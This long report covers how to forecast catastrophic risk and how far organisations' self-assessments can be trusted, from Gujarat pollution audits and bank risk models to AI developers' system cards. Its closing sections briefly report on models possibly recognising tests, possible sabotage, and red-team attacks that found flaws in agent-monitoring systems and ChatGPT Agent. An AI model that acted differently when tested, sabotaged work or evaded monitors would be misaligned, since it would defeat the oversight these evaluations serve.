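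The teams could also agree on a different answer. In an example from the paper, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they settle on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

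Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned forecasters to be paid by reciprocal scoring, paid by a proper scoring rule, or given no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work hard and answer honestly on questions of this kind.

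Reciprocal scoring, which pays two teams to match each other's forecasts, cannot correct an error that both teams share. Someone who predicted that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 would have lost money under it, because the tournament's experts and superforecasters both thought this unlikely. Both groups also expected slow growth in spending on AI training. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, neither group's range went above 20 per cent a year, while Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, put growth at between 34 and 91 per cent. Under reciprocal scoring, neither group would have had much reason to predict faster growth than the other expected.

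The method can also suppress information that only one person has. Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that large teams make this unlikely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 per cent. But if all 50 search in the same places, that chance could be close to 90 per cent. Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent also overstates the safety of layered defences.

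One proposed answer to shared bias is to recruit forecasters who have strong records and whom nobody has reason to think biased. This is reasonable for questions about next year, but for extinction it works only if people who forecast well in the short run also judge the long run well, and the tournament found no sign that they do. The organisers' choice of team could also decide the result. In 2022, a participant paid to match the superforecasters should have put the chance of extinction at about 1 per cent, and one paid to match the experts should have put it at about 6 per cent.

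Participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because someone who misjudges what their colleagues think may also misjudge other evidence. But people commonly assume that others think as they do, so those with unusual opinions often predict others' views badly, whether or not their own opinions are right.

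### Early indicators on a conditional tree

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed asking forecasters to judge both a distant question and which nearer questions would be most informative about it. The institute tried this in interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. Further events could branch from these, forming a conditional tree.

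Let U be extinction and C an indicator, such as a serious AI accident by 2030. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is already an average over the two possible answers:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Forecasters therefore cannot expect their own estimates to fall on average, since the possible rises and falls cancel out. What they can work out in advance is the expected size of the shift, in either direction:

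P(C) × |P(U | C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U | not C) − P(U)|.

Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 1 per cent and of the accident at 10 per cent, and would raise their extinction estimate to 5.5 per cent if the accident happened. To be consistent, they must lower that estimate to 0.5 per cent if the deadline passes without an accident. The expected shift is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9 percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 50 per cent but has a one in 10,000 chance of happening has an expected shift of only about 0.01 percentage points.

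In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a measure that likewise combines the size of an update with its probability, expressed as a share of the highest possible value. They turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their minds. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

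The best question scored only 6.3 per cent of the maximum. It asks whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale while the authorities fail to respond effectively, which would be a rather late warning. The next best scored 3.6 per cent and asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will have taken over decisions with such bad results that, for example, they freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for more than a year. The best question from the websites scored 0.28 per cent.

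All these figures describe how much people say they would change their minds. If the superforecasters share a mistaken idea of how an AI disaster would begin, they will confidently choose the wrong signs to watch. The experts put more weight than the superforecasters on advanced capabilities and on whether developers could make AI systems pursue the intended goals. The study had few participants, and every expert was worried while every superforecaster was sceptical, so it cannot show whether expertise or prior opinion explains the difference. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as the questions resolve from 2030, whether people change their minds as they said they would.

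Some indicators are also easy to hide. One highly rated question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million disabling an AI system that has sought power, for instance by acquiring resources or manipulating people. If a developer disabled such a system in secret, the public indicator would not change.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people who reject the numbers in someone else's tree can keep its structure and put in their own probabilities. If two people then still disagree about extinction, they can see which branch causes the disagreement.

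### Forecasting the effect of a policy

The most direct question about progress is how much a policy would change the probability of catastrophe. Comparing a forecast that assumes the government adopts the policy with one that assumes it does not can give a misleading answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain why, using mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic as an example.

Suppose a wave of disease is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mandate, a severe wave would kill 200,000 people and a mild one 50,000. A mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either case. The government would impose one in 80 per cent of severe waves and 20 per cent of mild ones. A forecaster who knows all this should predict 136,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 80,000 if there is none, because a mandate is a sign that the wave is severe. Someone who judged mandates by comparing the two forecasts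 would wrongly conclude that they increase deaths.

The same thing could happen with AI. Governments are more likely to impose strict controls after a frightening accident, so forecasters may predict a higher risk with controls than without them, even if the controls work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the paper, notes that the argument also applies to conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a policy goes ahead.

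Karger, Monrad and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. In the mask example, the forecasts would be 100,000 deaths with a mandate and 125,000 without. The baseline must also be a world without the policy. Suppose a treaty would cut a risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and has an even chance of passing anyway. The ordinary forecast is 1.5 per cent, and subtracting the 1 per cent forecast with the treaty from it would show only half of the treaty's benefit.

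Nobody can observe the same pandemic both with and without a policy, so the researchers used reciprocal scoring. Superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect Covid-19 deaths, which produced a ranking of the policies while the pandemic was still going on. The researchers say the ranking holds up against later studies. Those studies also had to estimate what would have happened under different policies, so the comparison is with other estimates rather than observed outcomes. The agreement is still encouraging because the later studies had far more data.

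Forecasters could consult daily death counts for Covid-19 and compare countries with different rules, but they have no similar data for a treaty on engineered pathogens. The effects of such a treaty are also likely to be small in absolute terms. A programme that cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would be very valuable, but a forecaster who rounds to the nearest half per cent would record no change. If both teams share a belief that treaties work, or that they don't, reciprocal scoring will reward them for repeating it.

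### What the AI panels have shown since 2025

In 2025 the institute began to question the same group of AI experts repeatedly, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Keeping the same panel makes it easier to tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because the membership changed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A small change in the panel's median is therefore weak evidence on its own.

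The panel seems to have underestimated AI progress, as the tournament's forecasters did in 2022. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Models overtook the panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. These comparisons cover individual benchmarks and do not score the panel's whole record.

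In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The paper defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2022 the superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts about progress on AI benchmarks. The questions and the experts were different then, so the reversal does not show how much anyone changed their mind.

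Forecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, but that alone does not justify raising their extinction estimates. Predicting a catastrophe also requires judging whether developers can control AI systems, whether anyone will misuse them, and whether defences will improve at the same pace. Faster progress could make each of these better or worse. The benchmark results are also not independent tests, because a single mistake about the speed of AI research would produce errors on all of them.

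In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators, although they disagreed greatly about extinction. If both groups expect the same things by 2030, observers cannot use what happens by then to tell which group is right about 2100.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

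## How accurate organisations are about their own risk

Anyone forecasting an accident at a particular plant, bank or laboratory has to rely largely on what its staff report. Staff know more about the dangers than outsiders do, but they may lose money or their jobs by reporting bad news. A reassuring report is weaker evidence of safety the more likely they would be to give the same report if the place were dangerous.

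Suppose 100 of 1,000 chemical plants are unsafe, and an assessor rates 98 per cent of the safe plants and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones as safe. The assessor then rates 882 safe plants and 80 unsafe plants as safe, so a plant with a safe rating still has an 8.3 per cent chance of being unsafe, only slightly below the 10 per cent chance before the assessment. If the assessor rated only 20 per cent of the unsafe plants as safe, that chance would fall to 2.2 per cent.

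The lenient assessor judges 902 of the 1,000 plants correctly, only two more than someone who called every plant safe without visiting any. A better guide is the likelihood ratio, here the chance that an unsafe plant gets a good report divided by the chance that a safe one does. At a ratio of 1, a good report gives no information about whether a plant is safe. The ratio is 0.82 for the lenient assessor and 0.20 for the strict one.

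When an assessor seldom admits to danger, a bad report is much stronger evidence than a good one and deserves attention. The lenient assessor fails 20 unsafe plants and 18 safe ones, so a bad report raises the chance that a plant is unsafe from 10 per cent to 53 per cent.

### Four sources of error

An organisation can misjudge its own risk because of its incentives. Staff who gain from a reassuring answer may judge the risk too low, sometimes without noticing. An organisation can also misjudge its risk because it lacks information. Workers at Davis-Besse had seen several signs of the corrosion in the reactor lid, but nobody had put them together, so even an honest manager would have called the plant safe.

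Shared assumptions are harder to catch, because the people who check an assessment may make the same mistake as the assessor. Before Fukushima, nuclear analysts generally assumed a plant that lost power would get it back within a day. Selective disclosure can mislead even when every published statement is true, as when a laboratory runs ten safety tests and publishes only the seven it passed.

These errors need different remedies. Paying an auditor independently of the organisation can remove a bad incentive but can't supply a missing measurement. A right to see all the records deals with selective disclosure. A second analyst will probably repeat the first one's assumptions if both trained on the same textbook.

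Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a mistaken risk estimate comes from incentives or honest error by comparing people who gain from a low estimate with people who don't. Mistakes that both groups make probably come from ignorance or a common assumption, while mistakes that grow with the reward are more likely to come from incentives. Researchers have made this comparison for factories and banks, where they could check the reports against what happened.

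### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

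Under the old rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. This happened even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

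The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and late in the second year the engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too.

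Under the old arrangement, the auditors reported that nearly 85 per cent of readings were within the legal limit, while the engineers found that only 56 per cent were. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 93 per cent of plants within the limit, and the engineers found 41 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell suspiciously close to the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

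These figures imply that an auditor's clean report was weak evidence under the old arrangement. A regulator who knew the engineers' results should have put the chance that a reading broke the limit at 44 per cent before seeing the audit, and at about 34 per cent after an auditor reported the reading as clean. Under the new arrangement, a clean report lowered the chance from about 38 per cent to 8 per cent. Both calculations assume that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a violation. If they sometimes did, a clean report was weaker evidence than these calculations suggest.

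Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned and paid it. This difference is strong evidence that the firms could have reported accurately all along, because a firm without the skill or equipment to measure pollution would have made the same errors at both sets of plants.

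The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though two results give some indication. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy began to affect pay, although the researchers did not randomise the timing. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old arrangement, perhaps because they thought the engineers might check there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

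Plants under the new arrangement also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Several very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore mattered most to managers who expected a severe penalty. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance, so a regulator who tracked only that share would have missed most of the progress.

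### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate how much capital they needed using their own models, as long as supervisors had approved them. A bank that judged its borrowers safer could hold less capital.

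Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as approvals came through. Two banks might therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one bank's estimate so far affected that bank's capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

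The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their models indicated. The underestimates were largest where a lower figure would save the most capital, and among banks short of capital. If the banks had used the actual default rates instead of their models' estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more.

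The models did worst on loans that banks made after the reform. The estimate for an existing borrower did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system, so the banks do not seem to have simply rewritten old figures. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law. A model may have predicted defaults reasonably well while nothing depended on it, then become less reliable once loan officers could save capital by lending to borrowers whose risk it underestimated. They accept that other explanations are possible, but the supervisors' approval did not guarantee accurate estimates.

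A similar comparison is possible when several banks share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the price of the loan, so they seem to have contained less information. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found differences of up to one percentage point in the average estimated chance of default, which is large compared with the median of 0.38 per cent in the German data.

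Trading losses offer a faster test. Large banks report a "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has 63 trading days, so a bank that estimates this accurately would exceed it 0.63 times per quarter on average. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks exceeded their value at risk an average of 0.09 times per quarter in the calm years up to 2006, 1.52 times during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 times afterwards. They had underestimated their risk during the crisis, when the information mattered most, and overestimated it in the other years. Because these errors offset each other, the average for the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected 0.63.

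The crisis surprised everyone, so the high figure for those years doesn't prove that any bank deliberately underestimated its risk. Stronger evidence is that banks exceeded their limits more often after their own capital had fallen, even compared with other banks in the same quarter. A fall of one standard deviation in capital led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, about twice the usual number. Weak banks have more to gain from a low risk estimate because raising new capital is expensive for them.

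Regulators compare these estimates with results. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and may have to hold more capital. But one year of data is a weak test even for events this common. A bank whose estimates are accurate has about an 11 per cent chance of five or more breaches through bad luck. A bank that exceeds its stated loss twice as often as it should, on two days in 100, has about a 43 per cent chance of having fewer than five.

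Begley and colleagues found that banks just over the five-breach threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. A bank that has already incurred the extra scrutiny has less to lose from another breach, which is a more likely explanation than its mathematicians becoming much less skilled between the fourth breach and the fifth.

### Countries that score their own readiness

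Governments also assess how well they could handle an epidemic. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 states, require each state to report annually on capacities such as laboratory testing and disease surveillance. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced voluntary joint external evaluations after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 showed how unprepared many countries were. In these evaluations, outside experts and the country's own officials score similar capacities together.

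*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared self-assessments with external evaluations for 93 states that had completed both in the same year. The researchers, who are WHO staff, converted the one-to-five scores to a 100-point scale. On average, countries scored themselves 13 points higher than external evaluators did, or about two-thirds of a level on the original scale. The gap fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to six in 2022–2023.

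By 2022–2023 the difference between self-assessments and external evaluations was no longer statistically significant for 25 of 28 indicators, although that period included only 22 external evaluations, too few to detect a small bias reliably. Governments may have become more candid, but the forms also changed. The earliest self-assessments didn't use the five-level scale, and later editions defined each level more clearly. External evaluations are also voluntary, and a government that exaggerates its readiness has a reason to avoid them, so the gap may be larger among states that have never had one.

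Inflated scores can still be informative if everyone inflates them by about the same amount. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores and the Universal Health Coverage (UHC) service coverage index* reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between self-assessed scores and the corresponding external scores. A donor could therefore use the self-assessments to identify roughly which countries are weakest, but not to decide whether a particular country is ready.

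According to Bishowkarma and colleagues, studies could not show a clear association between countries' Covid-19 outcomes and their scores from either self-assessments or external evaluations. The outcome data may be part of the reason, since a country with good laboratories will count more of its cases and deaths. Age, geography and political decisions also affected the toll. The scores may be better predictors for smaller outbreaks. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control in International Health Regulations during the first year of COVID-19 pandemic* cites a study of 2010 to 2016 in which a 10 per cent higher capacity score was associated with 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border disease events.

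The external evaluators were probably less inclined than governments to exaggerate, but they scored many of the same capacities. If those capacities matter less in a pandemic than the experts thought, or if the list omits something important, such as whether leaders act on their scientists' advice, an outside team will score a country more honestly but still misjudge how ready it is. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weak evidence that either measures readiness.

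### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA doesn't have enough specialists to examine every part. Airliners also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. But Boeing selected and paid the employees who acted for the FAA, and they worked under Boeing managers. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived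 undue pressure.

Incentives were only part of the problem. During development, Boeing changed the design to let MCAS move the tail's horizontal stabiliser about four times as far as originally planned, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an MCAS malfunction within seconds. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this one in a simulator with the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots would need.

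A more independent inspector could have resisted pressure from Boeing's managers, but might still have approved the aircraft if nobody had mentioned the change to MCAS, or if the inspector shared Boeing's view of how pilots react. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf, though Boeing still pays them.

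### When people report against themselves

Self-reporting has worked better where people had less to fear from it. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

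The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the next year. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they have learned. The FAA promises not to penalise pilots who report promptly, but this promise excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, so it offers little protection to reckless pilots.

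This arrangement addresses missing information as well as incentives, because a pilot who misreads a chart may be the only person who knows that the chart is confusing. The number of reports is a poor measure of risk, but the authorities need only a few clear reports to correct the chart. An admission is good evidence that something is wrong, just as a bad report from a lenient assessor is.

Companies sometimes police themselves effectively too. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that these firms later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The agency also inspected them less often afterwards, and their improvement suggests this was justified.

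In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), the same researchers studied US industrial sites that had promised to police themselves under the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if no one had explicitly threatened them with punishment when they made it. Sites with a history of violations, which most needed to change, were less likely to keep it. Both studies compare firms that chose to take part with firms that did not, so better managers could explain some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that self-policing should not replace inspections.

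### What makes an outside check informative

An auditor can be legally separate from a company and still add very little to the company's own safety assessment. Suppose the lenient assessor from the first example works for the company, and a strict outside auditor then reviews the plants that the assessor passed. If the auditor makes independent measurements and again passes 20 per cent of unsafe plants and 98 per cent of safe ones, 16 unsafe plants and 864 safe ones will pass both checks. The chance that a plant that passed is unsafe then falls from 8.3 per cent to 1.8 per cent. But if the auditor only reads the company's files and accepts whatever the assessor accepted, the chance stays at 8.3 per cent.

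Audits become even less reliable when the company chooses its auditor. Suppose it can quietly try up to three strict auditors and publish the first good report. Each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of passing an unsafe plant, so an unsafe plant has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one good report. A plant with a published good report then has a 5.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, compared with 2.2 per cent if someone else had picked a single auditor. This example assumes that every auditor is honest, but in a real market the auditors who pass more plants will also get more work.

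Random assignment and central payment removed this kind of shopping in Gujarat. The German banks could not pick or replace their supervisors either, but that was not enough, because the supervisors could not easily tell whether a complicated model was too optimistic. In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. Auditors probably became more accurate largely because they expected this check to affect their income, although the experiment cannot prove it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over time if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

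Outsiders cannot verify a one-in-100,000 chance of meltdown by repeating a measurement, but they can recheck the evidence behind the estimate, such as whether a generator started on the dates recorded in its log, or whether a laboratory left failed tests out of its report. Random checks catch widespread falsification quickly. Inspectors who repeat one test in five, chosen at random, have an 89 per cent chance of checking at least one of ten invented results. Such checks work only on records that the inspectors know exist, which is a difficulty for auditors of AI developers and for the IAEA when it examines a state's declaration. They also do not test the assumptions behind the estimate. Rechecking every generator at Fukushima would have shown that they worked, but not that a tsunami could flood nearly all of them at once.

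## AI developers' reports on their own safety

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, regularly publish assessments of how dangerous their models are. These assessments consider whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it could escape its developer's control. No AI model has yet caused such a catastrophe, so developers rely on indicators, most of which they choose, measure and interpret themselves.

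### From a threshold to a release

A developer first publishes a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5.1 model explains that, under this policy, a model reaches the CB-1 level if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

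Staff then test the model and decide whether the results put it above a threshold. The developer describes the tests and its conclusions in a system card, and its executives decide whether to release the model. The AI blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that one team at Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities, another criticises the findings, and the company's responsible scaling officer receives the result. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the final decision.

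| Step | Who controls it | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | The developer | Criticise the published framework |
| Testing the model | Mostly the developer | Run their own tests, with the access the developer grants |
| Interpreting the results | The developer's staff | Review the reasoning, sometimes with confidential evidence |
| Writing the system card | The developer | Publish separately, if their agreement allows it |
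| Releasing the model | The developer's executives | Governments have sometimes limited a release |

The US government intervened twice in 2026 to restrict AI models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time for assessments. Officials had already told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

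A developer can also change its own thresholds. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote CB-2, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help an attacker, while the new wording covers only those that could replace scarce, world-leading experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi says this weakens the threshold, because a model now has to be more capable to reach it. Anthropic may be right that expertise is the main obstacle to making such weapons, but staying below CB-2 is now easier than it was for earlier models.

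### Measurement and judgement in one system card

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, along with Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards for general use. Its biological tests included an exercise with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than three out of ten for feasibility.

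These are measured results, but they already include the opinions of participants and graders. Anthropic then judged that the model was below CB-2, noting among other things that the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. Without that score, readers can see that the model improved but can't tell how close it came to the threshold.

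Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more precise. It is met when AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic tracks this because a developer whose models speed up its research may reach dangerous capabilities before it has safeguards for them. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model had not doubled the pace. A few days earlier METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times.

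METR's figure referred to a more advanced model that Anthropic had not released, so the two statements do not directly contradict each other, but they give little reason for confidence. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 for the pace of progress, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the results were two or more. If each refit is equally credible, there is about a one in three chance that the pace had already doubled.

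The day after the release, Anthropic said in an update to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has a stronger incentive to admit risks there than in a system card. Whether or not that influenced Anthropic, people who read only the system card would have seen the less worrying conclusion.

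### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so methods already in use could have closed much of the shortfall.

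Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also left important decisions, such as whether to pause development, to be made later at their own discretion, so an outsider could seldom show that a company had broken its promise.

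The scores measure what companies put in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that they checked whether it contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A developer could therefore raise its score by rewriting the document without changing its practices, and a careful developer that wrote little down would score badly.

Legislation could make vague promises more attractive, because a company that promises less is less likely to be fined for breaking its promises. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The European Union's code of practice reduces this problem by requiring signatories to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria.

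The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, which the institute still listed as its latest in early December, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company received an A in any category, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

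Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so reviewers judged them on public information. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy as well as poor practice. SaferAI and the institute both ranked Anthropic first, but their agreement provides only limited confirmation because both relied heavily on what companies had chosen to publish. Neither score measures how likely a catastrophe is, and a company's grade could rise even if the danger from its models grew faster than its safeguards improved.

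### Where outsiders have checked

METR has agreed with several of Anthropic's main conclusions. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system cards that METR's tests supported the company's view that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 could do the work of its researchers. METR also agreed, in its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model was low. But it questioned some of the reasoning, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

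This agreement is less informative if METR had to use Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a risk report from February 2026, notes that the report relied substantially on private material, including Anthropic's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of staff.

METR had more direct access in February and March 2026, when it assessed the risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

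Outsiders have found weaknesses that developers had missed. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, also found new vulnerabilities. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had already released. The centre's test attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

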